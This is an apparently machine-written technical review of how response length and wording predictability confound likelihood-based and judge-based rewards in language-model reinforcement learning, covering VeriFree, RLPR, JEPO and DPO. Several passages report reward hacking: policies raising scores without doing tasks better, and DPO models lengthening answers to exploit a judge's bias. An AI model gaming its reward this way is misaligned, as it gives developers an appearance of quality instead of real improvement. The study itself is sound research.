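# Length and Fluency Confounds in Generation-Based Rewards for Language Models

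## How response probabilities and quality scores become rewards

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In this second phase, the model, called the policy, produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update makes responses with high rewards more probable. The reward stands in for something the developers want, such as a correct proof or a reply that suits a particular user, but it rarely measures this perfectly. The length of a response and the predictability of its wording can easily affect the reward.

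### From token probabilities to the probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short units such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To score a response the model did not write, the program feeds in the response and reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

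Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is "The capital is Paris." With invented but plausible figures:

| Token | Probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| capital | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| is | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| Paris | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| . | 0.8 | −0.223 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.26, so the model would produce exactly this response roughly one time in four. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in preference-based training, use the same general rule:

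$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the response and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Products like this shrink quickly as tokens are added, and a hundred tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about two in ten billion. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The sum is the log-probability of the response, about −1.35 in the example. Each token contributes at most zero, so a longer response can never have a higher log-probability than the shorter one it extends. If five more tokens follow at 0.8 each, the log-probability falls to about −2.47, whether or not the extra words improve the answer. Length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, gives −0.27 for the short response and −0.25 for the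 long one. The long response now scores higher, although the quality of neither has changed.

### Sampling, scoring and the group baseline

The forms of reinforcement learning relevant here sample several responses to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. The training program then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group baseline, which is the group's average reward, from the response's own reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a maths problem, three correct with reward 1 and two wrong with reward 0. The average is 0.6, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6.

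The update multiplies each advantage by the log-probability of its response and changes the policy so that the total goes up. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes this as a loss to minimise, which for one prompt with $G$ samples is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $A_i$ the advantage of sample $i$. Responses with positive advantages become more probable and responses with negative ones less so. The log-probability in this formula belongs to the update. It is there whatever the reward is, even when the reward is a plain right-or-wrong check.

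The baseline estimates the policy's average reward for that prompt. If all five answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so only differences within the group affect learning. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a close variant that compares each sample with the average of the *other* samples, so that a sample's own reward does not affect its baseline. In the example, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.75, which are slightly larger but in the same proportion.

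Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, adds one step. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained their models this way with 16 samples per question. In the five-answer example, the standard deviation is 0.49, and the advantages become +0.82 and −1.22. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with different reward ranges on one scale, but it erases the difference between a large gap and a tiny one. Two responses with rewards 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two responses with rewards 0.50 and 0.51. If the second pair differs only because one response is longer, GRPO gives that 0.01 gap the same weight as the gap of 1.

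Length can also affect training through the update itself, independently of the reward. In the version of GRPO described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the objective divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) notes that Liu and colleagues identified biases from this division and from the division by the standard deviation, and proposed a modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) applies a penalty at every token for drifting from a reference model. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek team suggest that the accumulated penalty may discourage long responses, though they don't offer an experiment that isolates this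 effect. A change in response length during training therefore doesn't by itself prove that the reward is faulty.

### Two families of reward

A generation-based reward comes from the probability that a model assigns to generating a given response. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, study a clean case. The policy writes a reasoning trace $z$, the text that precedes an answer. The training program then takes a reference answer $a^{\star}$ from the training data and computes how probable the policy finds it after that trace:

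$$R = \log \pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z)$$

where $p$ is the prompt. The policy does not have to write an answer of its own, and nobody has to check one. That makes the method attractive for long proofs and open-ended questions, where no automatic checker exists.

A judging reward comes from a verdict or score on the quality of a response. People can supply these judgments, but training needs far more than they can comfortably give, so developers often use a model, such as a language model prompted to act as judge. The judge in the DeepSeek-R1 supplement is prompted to answer the question itself first, then compare two assistants' answers with its own, correct their mistakes, and consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise.

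Or they may train a reward model, a network that outputs a single number for a response. This is the usual route in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then sample responses from the policy and optimise them against the reward model's ratings. The preference data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The standard link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

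$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses the form on the right, which applies the logistic function $\sigma$ to the difference in scores. This function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

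The labels record which response won, but not why. If the longer response won more often in the data, a reward model can fit the labels better by giving longer responses higher scores, and researchers have found reward models that favor longer responses. As precautions when building their helpfulness reward model, Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the whole set of 66,000 pairs.

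The two families can look alike when the judge is a language model, since its verdict also has a probability. Yang and colleagues describe a verifier that reads a prompt, a reference and the final step of a response, then outputs 1 or 0. When the verdict is 1, the "soft" reward is the probability of that 1. Because this is the probability of the verdict, not the response, a longer response adds no further factors to the product. Such a judge may still favour long responses, but that preference would come from its training or instructions, whereas a generation-based reward depends on length because of how it is calculated.

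Some rewards come from a rule, such as comparing a final number with the stored solution or running a program against tests. These rule-based rewards require neither a response's probability nor a judgment, and researchers often use them as the standard for evaluating the other two types of reward.

### Fixed responses and compared responses

Generation-based rewards have two uses. In one, the response stays fixed and the text before it varies, as in the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. One reasoning trace might raise the log-probability of "The capital is Paris." from −1.35 to −0.60 and another might lower it to −2.00, but both rewards cover the same five tokens. A description of a user can replace the trace, with a reward for raising the probability of a reply that the user liked. Because the response is fixed, its length cannot favour one trace over another within a group. It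 can still change how much a prompt counts, because traces can differ in 200 terms for a 200-token answer but only five for a five-token answer.

Other rewards compare different responses, so the number of negative log-probability terms also differs. Yang and colleagues describe a method that rewards each sampled response with its own log-probability, on the theory that a model's confidence correlates with correctness. The five-token and ten-token answers above have log-probabilities of −1.35 and −2.47. The group baseline is their mean, −1.91, so the short answer gets an advantage of +0.56 and the long one −0.56. The policy therefore moves toward the short answer even if both are equally good.

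One reward can combine both uses. For example, a description of a user might be rewarded when it raises the log-probability of the reply the user preferred more than that of the reply the user rejected. The description varies, but the reward still compares two replies that may differ in length.

### Length and fluency as confounders

A confounder is a factor that affects two things and so makes one look like a sign of the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Shoe size would predict reading scores fairly well, but rewarding children for having larger shoes would not improve their reading.

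Researchers who study language-model rewards use "confound" a little more loosely, to mean any feature that changes the reward without reflecting the quality the reward should measure. A reward has a length confound when it depends on response length in this way. Not every dependence on length is a confound, because a longer output may simply be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues point out. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. During training, its responses grew steadily longer while its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longer reasoning may well have helped it solve the problems. Deciding whether length is a confound therefore requires an assessment of quality that is independent of the reward.

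The fluency confound is the reward's dependence on how predictable the wording is, regardless of content. The example response could instead be "The capital remains Paris." The answer is still right, but "remains" is an odd word to choose there, and its probability might be 0.01, compared with 0.9 for "is". With the other tokens unchanged, the log-probability drops from −1.35 to −5.85. This one unusual word lowers the log-probability far more than the five extra tokens did. Length normalization does not correct this, because both versions have five tokens.

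### Offline and online responses

A person or another model writes an offline response before training starts. The training program samples an online response during training, from the model whose output it is judging. Both families of reward can use either kind of response, and Yang and colleagues likewise treat this design choice as separate from the source of the reward. A single method can also use both kinds. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sample the reasoning trace online but score it on an offline reference answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model may learn from offline preference pairs and then score online responses.

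Offline responses can be reused without collecting a fresh verdict at each step. According to Yang and colleagues, their drawback is that the feedback and the range of examples behind it stay fixed, which can leave poor coverage as the policy changes. With a generation-based reward, the stored text may also be worded in a way the scoring model would seldom produce, so the fluency of text written by someone else becomes part of the reward.

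### Why small dependences grow

Each update changes the policy very little, but training repeats the update hundreds or thousands of times, each time pushing the policy toward whatever earned more reward within the group. Once the responses to a prompt are about equally good, they may differ mostly in length and phrasing. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1. They had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

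When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model for WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. They compared responses of similar length from before and after training and found that only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

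## Answer length when the reward is the probability of one reference answer

A stored reference answer has the same length for every reasoning trace, so its length cannot favour one trace over another. Its length can still weaken the training signal, and long answers give almost no signal under the most direct version of the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also saw the reasoning traces themselves almost disappear when they trained on long answers.

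### Five rewards from the same token probabilities

Let the reference answer $a^{\star}$ have $n$ tokens, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the policy gives to its $t$-th token after the prompt $p$, the trace $z$ and the answer's earlier tokens. Researchers have combined these probabilities in at least five ways:

| Reward | Formula | Method built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z) = \prod_{t} q_t$ | VeriFree |
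| Log-probability | $\sum_{t} \log q_t$ | |
| Log-probability per token | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \log q_t$ | |
| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} q_t$ | RLPR |
| Group log-mean | $\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z_i)$ | JEPO |

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derived VeriFree from the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Suppose exactly one string counts as correct. After a given trace, the policy writes that string with probability $\pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z)$. It gets a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward equals that probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that using the probability itself as the reward never makes the gradient estimate noisier, because it removes the randomness of sampling an answer. The derivation requires a single correct string. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),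 a synthesis of research on errors in automatic verification, argues that VeriFree therefore has the same false negatives as exact matching.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. (Their full method also subtracts the score that the answer gets with no reasoning before it.)

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, aim to raise the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability over all the traces the policy might write. The log-probability reward instead raises the average of the logarithms, which by Jensen's inequality is never larger. JEPO narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities over the $G$ traces sampled for a prompt before taking the logarithm. Since the whole group shares one reward, a trace's advantage is that reward minus the same quantity computed without the trace.

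Now suppose that every token of the answer has probability 0.90 after one trace and 0.91 after a slightly better one:

| Reward | 10 tokens at 0.90 | 200 tokens at 0.90 | Gain from 0.91, 10 tokens | Gain from 0.91, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.0000000007 | 0.04 | 0.000000006 |
| Log-probability | −1.05 | −21.07 | 0.11 | 2.21 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
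| Average token probability | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two columns of gains matter most because the baseline removes the reward that the traces share. With the plain probability, the same improvement in reasoning raises the reward about seven million times more for the short answer than for the long one. With the log-probability, the gain is 20 times larger for the long answer, and with either per-token reward it is the same for both.

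JEPO's reward equals the log-probability when all traces are equally good. With a group of the two traces above and a 200-token answer, JEPO gives the better trace an advantage of +1.62 and the worse one −0.59. The log-probability reward, with each trace compared against the other, would give +2.21 and −2.21.

Probability per token varies within real answers. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability in reasoning responses rose steadily from the first tokens to the last. If reference answers follow the same pattern, longer ones will tend to have a higher per-token average, so length normalization will not make scores fully comparable across prompts.

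### What dividing by the answer's length can change

Dividing the rewards for one prompt by $n$ also divides the group baseline by $n$, so every advantage shrinks by the same factor and the order of the traces doesn't change. The division does change how much this prompt counts relative to others. In the example, a 200-token answer counts 20 times as much as a ten-token one under the log-probability, but the two count equally after the division.

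GRPO removes even that difference, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

$$\frac{r_i/n - \text{mean}(r/n)}{\text{std}(r/n)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Yu and colleagues themselves call length normalization redundant for GRPO, though possibly crucial for algorithms that do not normalize within the group.

There is a complication in the update. The reward depends on the policy's own parameters, so its gradient has two parts. For the log-probability reward they are

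$$\log \pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid p) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z)$$

The left part reinforces traces that make the answer probable, and in practice it includes a baseline. The right part is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy to predict the stored answer after the trace. Dividing the reward by $n$ shrinks both parts, but standardizing the advantages restores only the left one. Length normalization can therefore shift the balance between learning to reason and learning to copy the reference.

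JEPO is more sensitive to length normalization because it averages inside the logarithm. Tang and colleagues warn against normalizing there and say that JEPO does not work well on proofs when they do, though they give no figures. In the example, the better trace supplies 90% of the average without normalization, so the supervised part of the update concentrates on that trace. With normalization, the 200-token answer has per-token values of 0.90 and 0.91, so the two traces count almost equally, which may explain the poor results on proofs.

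Taking a logarithm never changes which of two traces ranks higher, but averaging the token probabilities can. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities 0.3 and 1.0 after one trace, and 0.6 and 0.6 after another. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, while the averages are 0.65 and 0.60. The first trace ranks higher under RLPR's average and the second under VeriFree's product, so RLPR's reward is not a rescaled version of VeriFree's.

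### How the rewards compare on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested all five rewards on two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short mathematical answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca and NuminaProof (about 50,000 examples each), have mostly long answers. Alpaca contains general instructions and replies, and NuminaProof contains theorems with full proofs. For comparison, they trained with a right-or-wrong reward for exact matches, and with SFT on the reference answers without any trace.

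Apart from JEPO, which has its own group calculation, the reinforcement learning runs compared each trace with the average of the others and did not divide by the standard deviation, so length normalization could affect the results. The table gives the results for 32 traces per prompt, averaged over two runs. The left number in each cell is the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The right number is the perplexity of the reference answer, calculated from the average log-probability per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half.

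| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 137.3 | 14.0 / 13.1 |
| Right-or-wrong | 42.7 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 15.3 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 1.8 |
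| Log-probability per token | 43.7 / 2.3 | 56.1 / 1.6 | 32.2 / 2.3 | 38.1 / 2.0 |
| SFT without a trace | 14.4 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 2.1 |

The rewards differ little in greedy accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every probability-based variant beat the right-or-wrong reward at this group size, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the two log-probability rewards scored a few tenths of a point below it, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Length normalization changed accuracy by less than one point in every setting, as expected when all the answers are short.

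Perplexity differs sharply between these rewards. Raising a correct answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 barely increases the plain probability reward but greatly increases the log-probability reward. A policy trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, while training with the right-or-wrong reward more than doubled Qwen's perplexity on DeepScaleR. Spreading probability across answers lowers accuracy when the policy samples its answers instead of decoding greedily. With sampling, Qwen solved 44.2% of MATH problems after log-probability training, 53.3% after probability training and 55.4% after right-or-wrong training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this explains why Tang and colleagues, who evaluated with sampled answers, had found the log-probability reward weaker.

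The perplexity gains are not independent evidence of better answers, since log-probability training optimises nearly the same quantity. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Numina, a mathematics dataset, training with a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy but did not make the reference answers more probable. They point out that their checker accepts many forms of a correct answer, and training can favour any of them.

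Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only with groups of four traces per prompt, because a reward for the whole group is harder to compute efficiently when groups are larger. With greedy decoding, they found no strong difference between JEPO and the log-probability reward, and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worth it in their setting. With sampled answers, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than the log-probability reward in all four settings.

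### Why the plain probability fails on long answers

The long-answer datasets have no checker, so perplexity is the only measure of success. These runs used four traces per prompt. The right-hand number in each cell is now the average length of the reasoning trace in tokens.

| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
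| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| Log-probability per token | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
| SFT without a trace | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

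Training with the plain probability as the reward left both models' performance on proofs unchanged. The untrained Llama model's perplexity of 3.62 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.28, much lower than in the example above. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of roughly $10^{-112}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Even if one trace made the proof a thousand times more probable than another, both would receive a reward of zero.

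The supervised part of the update does not help either. VeriFree's update for trace $i$ is

$$A_i\, \nabla \log \pi(z_i \mid p) + R_i\, \nabla \log \pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the probability of the answer. Zhou and colleagues chose this weighting on purpose, so that the policy would not learn to write a correct answer after a flawed trace. With a long answer $R_i$ is practically zero for every trace, good or bad, so the policy does not learn from the reference text at all. The log-probability reward gives the supervised part a weight of 1.

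On Alpaca, the plain probability reward did change the models, but Llama's perplexity got worse while Qwen's improved a little. A likely reason is that some Alpaca replies are short. Those replies would supply nearly all of the signal, and the policy would adapt to them regardless of the effect on the rest.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, about 61,000 in all. On that data VeriFree raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 8B base model on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model. They describe the filter as a way to improve data quality and reduce the dataset's size. Yu and colleagues read it as a remedy for the instability of long answers, and their own experiment supports them. They trained a Qwen 2.5 7B model on answers without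 a length limit, using either the average token probability or the likelihood of the whole sequence:

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| RLPR with average token probability | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| RLPR with sequence likelihood | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| VeriFree, with short answers only | 47.6 | 49.0 |

Sequence likelihood lowered scores by about 22 points on each test and left the model worse than with no training. VeriFree, which also uses the likelihood of the whole answer, improved the same model when the answers were short. The two runs also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. It's also unclear what Yu and colleagues ran. Their formula for sequence likelihood takes an $n$-th root, which would be a form of length normalization, but their explanation of the failure fits the plain product. They argue that a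 longer answer is more likely to contain at least one very improbable token, and that a tenfold change in that token's probability changes the whole product tenfold.

### Reasoning traces that shrink

Every reward that worked on long answers also eliminated the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues include formatting tokens in trace length, and the five tokens listed for SFT are all formatting, so a nine-token trace is nearly empty. Training with such short traces is effectively SFT, which explains why the perplexities in the table are so close to those in the SFT row. The paper attributes the shortening to the log-probability rewards, but rewarding the average token probability shortened the traces just as much.

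On short answers, the log-probability rewards shortened traces early in training, and then the length recovered. On MATH, Llama's traces went from 327 tokens before training to 299 at the end, and Qwen's went from 222 to 381. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no such dip with the plain probability or the right-or-wrong reward. In VeriFree's own experiments, responses became longer. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B model's responses grew from 613 to 776 tokens and a 4B model's from 825 to 1,241. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the policy was exploring longer reasoning to reach more accurate answers.

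To find out what started the shrinking, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems per dataset. They then correlated the length of each trace with the log-probability of the reference answer after it. Over all the proof data pooled, the correlation was slightly positive but close to zero. Within a single problem, it was clearly negative on average. The two can differ because some problems have both longer traces and more predictable answers than others. Training responds to the correlation within a problem because the group baseline only compares traces for the same prompt. Shorter traces therefore tended to have higher advantages from the start, and the policy moved toward them.

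The same measurement fits the other cases. On MATH, longer traces for the same problem tended to have lower log-probability, and traces shrank for a while under that reward. These longer traces tended to have slightly higher plain probability, and traces did not shrink under that reward. Yu and colleagues report almost no correlation between RLPR's reward and response length, with an average of −0.06 and a significant correlation for only 8% of prompts. But they appear to have had just eight responses per prompt, so only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

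It is hard to say whether this is strictly a length confound. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also observed that the untrained model assigned a higher probability to the reference answer directly after the question than after its own reasoning trace. If traces do make the reference proof harder to predict, then the reward measured what it was designed to measure. But the designers wanted reasoning that leads to better proofs, and nobody graded the proofs to check whether they improved.

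Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies. One was a stronger penalty for drifting away from the initial model. Another was a penalty on short traces:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = r \cdot \min(|z| - \ell_0,\, 0)$$

Here $|z|$ is the length of the trace and $\ell_0$ is a threshold, for which they tried values from 100 to 500 tokens. They set $r$, the penalty per missing token, to roughly cancel the reward the policy had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 steps. Both penalties kept the traces long but lowered the log-probability of the reference answers, and stricter penalties lowered it more.

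The third remedy addressed the possibility that the model was not used to writing a proof after a trace. The initial model generated traces and was then trained to predict the reference answers that followed them, but not the traces themselves. After reinforcement learning from this "warm start", traces were about 100 to 200 tokens long. Perplexity on NuminaProof still only matched that of SFT at equal compute.

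The authors admit that this leaves the collapse partly unexplained. They suggest that long traces may take longer to train because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. Short traces would then be ahead early on and lose their lead later, as on MATH. But that does not explain why the plain probability showed no dip on MATH, and the penalties on short traces should have helped by giving long traces more time to improve. The authors also suggest that a model writing a long answer can do the necessary reasoning in its internal layers as it writes, while a five-token answer is too short for this. They propose testing this on datasets whose answers range from short to long, to see whether there is a transition.

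### Longer training and later evidence

Tang and colleagues had a better result on proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 58,000 proofs from the same Numina collection. At both sizes, JEPO made held-out reference proofs more probable than SFT did after the same number of passes through the data, and it levelled off at a better value. They estimated this probability from four traces per problem, which can only understate it on average and so does not explain JEPO's lead. Each pass takes more compute with JEPO, however, because it generates four traces for every prompt.

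Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to the training set-up, saying that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer, with 64 or 128 prompts per update instead of 8 and a learning rate 25 times lower. Tang and colleagues also used larger models, which may matter as much. They report the likelihood of the proofs but not the length of the reasoning traces, so it isn't known whether JEPO's reasoning remained intact when it won.

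Much of the improvement on proofs came from the supervised part of the update. When Tang and colleagues reduced its weight from about 1 to 0.01 for the 70B model, progress on proofs slowed considerably, and without it the model levelled off at a worse likelihood. On MATH, small weights had worked better. They speculate that a trace for a short problem contains the full working, so the answer follows easily, whereas a trace for a proof is only an outline and the policy still has to learn to write the proof.

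Later work in 2026 supports the findings on short answers. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics and general questions, using either a right-or-wrong reward or the log-probability of the reference answer. Average accuracy in mathematics and science was 31.5% with both rewards, while on general benchmarks it was 36.4% with the log-probability reward and 34.6% with the right-or-wrong reward. Their answers are short enough to fit in a box at the end of a response, so the experiment doesn't test proofs. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) cites the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues as evidence that log-probability is the most robust of these rewards, and tries to fix a different weakness, which is that a few very improbable tokens dominate the sum. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published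 a replication of the collapse on long answers, or a run that keeps the reasoning and clearly beats SFT because of it.

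## Length bias when two responses are compared by their probabilities

The two responses in a preference pair usually differ in length, so a reward that compares their probabilities sums more token log-probabilities for the longer one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the most popular methods of this kind, divides each response's probability by the probability a reference model gives it. This cancels the effect of length only until the policy starts to change.

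### The implicit reward of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 so that developers could train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes, and a constant $\beta$ sets its price. For any given reward, the best policy is

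$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The remaining term is the implicit reward. DPO's loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$.

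A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward is one too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Before training, the two models are identical, so every term is zero regardless of length. Dividing by the reference probability thus removes the advantage short responses have in plain log-probability. Once the policy changes, the number of terms matters again.

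Suppose each token of a 300-token response has gained 0.02 in log-probability over the reference model, making it about 2% more probable, and each token of an 80-token response has gained 0.05. Leaving out $\beta$, the implicit reward is the sum of these gains, which is 6 for the long response and 4 for the short one. Averaging the gains per token would instead rank the short response higher.

The sum doesn't always favour length. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so training can lower both. If each token had instead lost 0.02 in the long response and 0.05 in the short one, the sums would be −6 and −4, and the short response would rank higher.

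The choice between the sum and the average also matters when the responses stay fixed and a description of the user varies. If a description produces the original gains and the user preferred the 300-token reply, the description's reward is +2 with the sum and −0.03 with the average.

### How much longer DPO makes responses

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of length exploitation in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Despite these small gaps, the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$,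 which let the policy move further from the reference model, led to longer answers.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original goal and repeats the derivation. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

When the preferred response is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the policy less. Ordinary DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\Delta)$. If the 300-token response in the example is the preferred one and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\Delta$ is 0.2 and the weight is 0.45. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a value Park and colleagues used for HH, the weight drops to 0.08. When the preferred response is shorter, the added term raises the pair's weight.

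The penalty brought the average answer length close to its level before DPO. To measure quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. At the same average length, models with the penalty won more often, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. The models without it reached that length only because a high $\beta$ kept them near the reference model, which also limited what else they could learn.

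Results during training on HH support the same conclusion. Standard DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO first learns to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

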